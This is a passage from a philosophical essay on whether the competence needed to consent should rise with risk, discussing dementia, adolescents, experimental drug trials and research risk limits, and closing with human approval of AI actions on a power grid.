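Medhi, a man with moderate dementia, has the first right but not the second. He has given blood for years and wants to give it again, although he cannot remember how this differs from giving plasma. His consent is valid, and nobody has a good reason to stop him. He also wants to join an early trial of a cancer drug, which he wrongly believes will cure him. Bromwich and Millum think that he can consent to this too, but that others may step in because the risks are serious and he cannot take responsibility for them.

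On this account, risk affects whether others may interfere, not whether Medhi can consent. The law's treatment of adolescents then makes sense without a higher standard for refusing. A 14-year-old with a burst appendix can agree to surgery, and nobody has a reason to stop her. If she refuses, doctors may override her because she lacks the right against paternalism and would probably suffer great harm. In Medhi's trial, others may instead override his acceptance.

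Bromwich and Millum's account also offers a possible answer to den Hartogh. On this view, a person has the final say once she can be responsible for what she does, and people judge responsibility every day outside hospitals. But those judgements do not clearly support Bromwich and Millum's claim that a 14-year-old cannot be responsible for her decisions. Most people would blame a 14-year-old for cruelty, and English law holds children criminally responsible from the age of ten. If responsibility comes in degrees, someone has to decide how much is enough. If an unusually mature adolescent like X is responsible, their account gives her a claim against the judges who overrode her.

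If Joe can value his life but cannot take responsibility for risking it, his acceptance of surgery is real consent, but his refusal can be overridden. If he can take that responsibility, his refusal should normally stand. Bromwich and Millum allow an exception, even for fully competent adults, when the interference is fairly minor and the harm it would prevent is especially grave. That exception would be hard to apply to Joe, because surgery on a man who has refused it is hard to describe as minor.

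## Decisions whose consequences no one can fully understand

A patient who falls short of a rising standard can still gain the final say by showing more ability, as Joe could by raising his from 50 to 70. But no patient can do this if the standard rises beyond human ability. Wicclair feared that assessors' motives would lead to "unattainably high" standards, but a standard could also become unattainable without anyone intending it, if some decisions are dangerous or obscure enough.

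### Treatments nobody understands yet

Experimental therapies may be decisions of this sort, because even the doctors who offer one don't know how well it works or what harm it does. One objection in the literature on sliding scales builds on this, and it applies to Buchanan and Brock's critics as well as to Buchanan and Brock. Both sides assume that risky treatments justify a higher standard of competence at least partly because they are often harder to understand. Beauchamp and Childress, who reject a standard based on risk, accept one that rises with difficulty, as Wicclair does. With the reasoning filled in, the objection runs like this:

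1. The harder a treatment is to understand, the more ability a patient needs to consent to it.
2. Nobody knows the consequences of an experimental therapy.
3. If that makes it the hardest of all treatments to understand, no patient has enough ability, and nobody can ever give informed consent to one.
4. If it instead leaves patients with less to understand, they need less ability to try an experimental drug than to choose between two familiar ones.
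5. Neither result is acceptable, so a standard that rises with difficulty does not work for experimental therapies.

Step 3 is mistaken because a patient can understand the decision to try a treatment without knowing what the treatment will do. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a drug has worked in animals, that no human has taken it, and that it may do nothing or kill her. If she grasps this and can weigh it against her other options, she understands her situation as well as anyone does.

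Manduca-Barone (2015), in *The Ethically Required Level of Mental Capacity Needed for Consent to Participate*, a doctoral thesis about terminally ill people in clinical trials, describes an investor choosing between two investments. They cost the same and involve equally difficult forms, sums and jargon, but one has a 99.9% chance of returning 2.5%, and the other will return something between 0 and 5%. Manduca-Barone thinks it would be odd to require more competence for the second, because not knowing the return doesn't make the investment harder to understand.

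Peter is in a better position than the patient, since he knows the worst that can happen. The first people to take a new drug may suffer an injury nobody has thought of. But they can still understand that the drug might kill them or harm them in unforeseen ways.

Step 4 is less absurd than it sounds, because a patient with fewer facts to learn does have an easier task in that respect. But trials bring their own difficulties. Participants often mistake research for treatment chosen for their benefit, an error known as the therapeutic misconception. Manduca-Barone imagines Sandy, a 45-year-old with terminal cancer who wants to join a Phase I trial, which tests how toxic a drug is and what dose people can tolerate. She comes to see the drug as a miracle cure, and the researchers turn her away, although nobody has ever questioned her competence to make medical decisions.

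He concludes that a dying person needs more ability to consent to research than to treatment. His reasons, besides the misconception, are that researchers' aims differ from those of a doctor treating a patient and that desperation makes dying people easy to exploit. All three make it harder to decide well, so a supporter of a fixed standard can accept them.

Manduca-Barone denies that danger could justify the higher requirement. Researchers may ethically run a trial only when experts disagree about which treatment is better, a condition called clinical equipoise. If they do, the new treatment cannot look much worse than the standard one, and a cancer patient who would otherwise face harsh chemotherapy takes on little extra danger by joining. A scale based on risk would therefore require no more competence to join the trial than to accept standard treatment. This argument fits a trial that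 compares a promising drug with an established one, but not Sandy's trial, which Manduca-Barone himself describes as having a fairly poor ratio of risk to benefit.

### How fast the threshold rises

Under Buchanan and Brock's rule, a decision could be so dangerous that nobody is competent to make it, even if it is easy to understand. The rule requires more ability as the expected harm increases, but human ability has a limit. If the required ability rises steadily with the harm, it will exceed that limit for the most dangerous choices. The rule avoids this result if the required ability levels off below the limit.

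The table compares two invented curves that relate the competence threshold to the stakes. The stakes are measured in expected deaths, the number of people at risk multiplied by each one's chance of dying. Both curves start at 30, the threshold Joe faces for accepting his operation, when one person has a 1% risk of dying. The first rises 10 points whenever the stakes grow tenfold. The second does the same until it reaches 70, then stays there.

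| Expected deaths | Threshold that keeps rising | Threshold that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (a 1% risk to one person) | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 (a 10% risk to one person) | 40 | 40 |
| 1 (certain death for one person) | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 70 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 70 |
| 1,000,000 | 110 | 70 |

The first curve reaches 100, the highest score any human can get, after seven tenfold increases in the stakes. Beyond that point, nobody is competent. On the second curve, a person with an ability of 70 is competent however high the stakes are.

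A patient who decides only for herself never gets near the end of the first curve, because she has only one life to lose. On that curve, she needs an ability of 50 to choose certain death. Joe's thresholds rise more steeply, from 30 for a 1% risk to 70 for a 60% risk, but a curve of the same kind through those two points still gives only 75 for certain death and reaches 100 at about 13 deaths. For the threshold to reach 100 at one death, it would have to rise by 35 points with every tenfold increase in risk.

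This should only partly reassure patients. On Kim and Berens' scale, 100 stands for perfect abilities, so a threshold of 90 or 95 might already exclude nearly everyone. Manduca-Barone rejects any requirement of complete competence because it would make deciding about research impossible. He agrees with Beauchamp and Childress that people's actions are rarely, if ever, fully autonomous.

Defenders of sliding scales seldom say exactly how the required level of ability rises with risk. Buchanan and Brock, quoted by Manduca-Barone, say that the highest level should ensure that the patient makes no significant mistakes in reasoning or deciding, but not how much ability that would take. Kim and Berens come closer, with a diagram that places the high-risk threshold inside the zone of uncertainty, below everyone who is obviously competent. But they offer the threshold positions in the diagram only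 as examples and do not show how quickly the threshold moves between them.

Their case for a moving threshold also depends on the threshold having an upper limit. In their comparison, a fixed threshold wrongly overrides a larger number of competent people overall, because the moving one is more lenient for low-risk decisions, which are much more common than high-risk ones. If the threshold for high-risk decisions were above everyone's ability, it would override every dangerous choice and reduce that advantage.

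A ceiling on the standard of competence is harder to justify. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* requires that everyone who clearly should decide for themselves must pass. This rules out a standard nobody can meet, but it does not explain why a threshold that rises with danger should stop rising.

The best argument for a rising threshold, that extra ability provides a margin for error, doesn't explain it either. Suppose that even the ablest people make a mistaken choice 0.5% of the time, and a choice stands only if the expected deaths from mistakes are below 0.01. The ablest person may then choose something certain to kill her, since the expected deaths are 0.005, but not something certain to kill ten people, since the expected deaths are 0.05. If the limit were 0.001, nobody could make a fatal choice even for herself, because the rule would require fewer mistakes than human beings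 can manage.

### If not the patient, then who?

Manduca-Barone describes a man with advanced pancreatic cancer who has at most six months to live. Chemotherapy offers his best chance of living out the year. He wants to join a high-risk trial of a new drug instead, and if the researchers give him the drug, he will lose the limited benefit of chemotherapy. Suppose that under a risk-relative standard no one, including him, is competent to choose the trial.

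Chemotherapy may also fail the patient, and so may doing nothing. If the standard depends on the danger of each option by itself, all of his options are grave, and he may not be competent to choose any of them. One of them will happen anyway, so a standard that disqualifies him from both accepting and refusing the drug does not protect him from danger.

This reply works against a threshold that depends on the danger of the option by itself or of the decision as a whole, but not against Buchanan and Brock's rule, which compares each choice with the alternatives. Two options cannot each be substantially worse than the other, so at least one of them never needs the maximal level of ability. When experts cannot tell whether the new drug is better or worse than chemotherapy, the rule, read naturally, requires only the intermediate level for the man to choose either.

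If the assessor does think the drug substantially worse, the rule could still leave everybody competent to refuse it and nobody competent to accept it. The asymmetry would then amount to a ban on the drug.

Passing the decision to a surrogate protects the patient only if the surrogate decides better. Joe's sister plausibly would, because doctors know that his operation is safe and she can follow their advice. The man with cancer might have a wife who, like his doctors, knows no more about the new drug than he does. She would also have to guess how much suffering he would accept for an extra month of life. If he would choose against his own values 5% of the time and she would choose against them 8% of the time, giving her the decision makes a mistake more likely.

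That comparison gives a reason for the ceiling, because raising the threshold makes sense only while the people it disqualifies would decide worse than whoever would decide for them. The ceiling would vary with the case and would sometimes be lower for an untested drug than for a familiar one, since advisers can contribute less to a decision about the untested one. The ceiling would not protect every patient. The wife knows less about her husband's wishes than he does, but she may be less frightened, and fear of death can distort a choice as badly as ignorance can.

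Bielby (2006), in *The Competence of Cognitively Vulnerable Participants to Consent to Biomedical Research*, reaches a similar test by another route. For people whose competence is in doubt, such as adolescents and adults with dementia or schizophrenia, he asks whether judging a person competent would do more harm to her rights than judging her incompetent. His framework comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that people have moral rights simply because they can act for purposes. Bielby does not apply it to decisions that are too hard for everybody. If he did, a finding of incompetence would often seem the more harmful mistake, because it would take away a person's choice without leading to a better decision.

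Disqualifying everyone would also rule out some medical research. International guidelines let researchers enrol adults who cannot consent in studies that offer them no benefit only if the risk is minimal or, when the research is especially valuable, slightly higher. If no adult were competent to consent to a riskier study of this kind, that limit would apply to all adults.

### What consent cannot authorise

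For some studies that result seems right. Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, imagine a study that enrols ten competent adults and gives each a 50% chance of dying. The study has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a slightly better treatment for a common illness. If enough people have the illness, the expected benefit could outweigh the five expected deaths. Segal and Wendler still think the study would be unethical. Most review committees agree that some risks are too high even for consenting adults, although most regulations set no limit.

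A defender of a steep sliding scale could explain this by saying that nobody is competent to join. Segal and Wendler's explanation is better because it does not imply that ten clear-headed volunteers cannot understand a coin toss. Consent works by waiving a right. When a woman invites a guest into her home, she waives her right that he stay out, so he may enter. The power to waive rights has limits that do not depend on a person's abilities. For example, nobody can make it permissible for others to enslave her by agreeing to it.

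They set the limits by asking which power of consent would be best for people to have. An unlimited power would let us agree to Russian roulette. Some of us would do so by mistake, because we are poor judges of our own interests, and hardly anyone would gain from having the option. So we are better off with a power that excludes such risks. Segal and Wendler approach the same question from another view, that the power to consent is part of being an autonomous person, and consider that view's implications separately.

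They do not say that people can consent only to what is good for them. That rule would forbid even a small sacrifice for someone else and leave people no freedom to make a bad bargain. It would also mean that some adults could consent to a haircut and others could not, depending on how well they judged their own interests.

Other writers defend a limit on research risk by arguing that very dangerous studies would damage public trust in research. Segal and Wendler reply that, on that argument, such a study would become acceptable if researchers kept it secret or ran it while a war distracted everyone. Their own limit would still apply, because it concerns what researchers do to participants.

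Segal and Wendler's argument, like the case for a rising threshold, depends on people making mistakes. But their limit applies to everyone regardless of ability, so a volunteer cannot escape it by proving that she is exceptionally able, just as no amount of wisdom would let her sell herself into slavery. Libertarians object that this infringes her right to decide what happens to her body. The objection has some force for the rare volunteer who understands the risk and truly wants to take it, but Segal and Wendler answer that a power broad enough for her would be too dangerous for everyone else.

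The limit need not stop a dying man from trying an experimental drug, because it applies to net risks, those that exceed the study's potential to benefit the participant. A drug that might kill him or save his life can have a low net risk, but the same drug could have a very high net risk for a healthy volunteer. Segal and Wendler think moral theory cannot settle whether the highest acceptable risk of death is 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 10,000, and that reasonable people have to judge.

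### Better evidence, more scrutiny, or a broad understanding

The rising-evidence version keeps the threshold for competence fixed but requires more certainty that a person meets it as the stakes rise, so someone can fail because nobody can be sure enough that she passes. If wrongly honouring a choice is 99 times as bad as wrongly overriding it, the assessor should want to be 99% sure that the person is competent, and 99.9% sure if it is 999 times as bad. No interview gives that much confidence, especially as there is no gold standard to check interviews against. With high enough stakes, this version also disqualifies everyone.

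Patients deciding about their own lives are unlikely to face that problem, since few people would call a needless death 999 times as bad as forcing treatment on a competent adult. The problem grows more serious as more people are at risk.

The rising-scrutiny version avoids this defect because the assessor ends every inquiry, however long, by choosing the likelier verdict, so doubt alone cannot exclude everybody. But the inquiry takes time. A man with six months to live cannot spend three of them in interviews, and a rule that always required another interview would prevent him from deciding, just as a threshold of 110 would.

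An inquiry can also make people more able to decide. Manduca-Barone wants every dying person who is considering a trial to talk to a Subject Rights Advocate who has no connection to the study. The advocate would explain the trial, correct misunderstandings, and then judge whether the person is competent. Bielby argues that people of doubtful competence have a claim to this kind of help. Both proposals would help people meet the standard of competence without lowering it.

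Manduca-Barone also shows that people can meet a demanding standard if its author spells it out. He requires a high level of understanding, but allows people to be "imperfect" in appreciating how the facts apply to them and in reasoning about those facts, as long as they do both largely by themselves. He tests this standard on George, an invented 22-year-old college basketball player with advanced colon cancer. Standard treatment offers George at best a 50% chance of remission, but it would end his season. A Phase I trial might let him keep playing, but nobody knows its remission rate. George's doctor, who recruits for the trial, recommends it, as do George's parents and coach.

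George meets the standards for understanding, appreciation and reasoning, but the advocate finds him incompetent because his choice is not voluntary enough. He says that living as long as possible matters most to him and admits that standard treatment is more likely to achieve that, but he chooses the trial because everyone around him favours it.

The verdict is open to doubt. Many competent people follow their family's advice on a hard decision, and George also wants to play basketball, which the trial makes possible. Part of the advocate's evidence that George isn't choosing for himself is that his choice doesn't match what he ranked first. Using that as evidence comes close to judging the choice itself, so the standard may in practice exclude people who could meet it in theory.

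English law limits the demand more simply. It requires only a broad understanding of the reasonably foreseeable consequences, so patients don't have to understand what no one can foresee. The man with cancer needs to know that the drug is untested, that it may shorten his life, and that he may have to give up chemotherapy to take it. Most adults can understand this. Because the standard depends on what is known, the possibility that the unknown consequences are terrible neither raises nor lowers it.

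### When the danger falls on other people

If the required level of competence keeps rising with the stakes, it reaches the limit of human ability only when the stakes go far beyond one person's life. Most patients don't face such decisions, but people who have to approve the actions of AI systems might. Suppose a system managing a power grid proposes to disconnect part of it, and an engineer has a few minutes to say yes or no. She may be unable to work out everything that will follow. Drane, Buchanan and Brock wrote about patients and did not extend their rules to cases like hers.

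A patient who consents waives their own rights, but the engineer cannot waive the rights of people whose homes and hospitals would lose power. However able she is, she has authority only because an employer or a law has given it to her, and the risks she accepts must still be justified to the people who bear them. The EU's AI Act treats competence and authority as separate requirements. Organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

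A threshold that nobody can meet also has a different effect in the engineer's case. The man with cancer must end up with one of his options, but the engineer can often refuse, wait, or ask for a smaller step that she can reverse. Finding that no single person is competent to approve the action may therefore be a good reason not to take it, though perhaps not in an emergency. If leaving the grid alone could black out the whole region, refusing is as dangerous as approving, and declaring the engineer incompetent would leave the decision to the AI system or to chance. As with the surrogate, her employer would have to ask whether either would lead to a better decision than hers.
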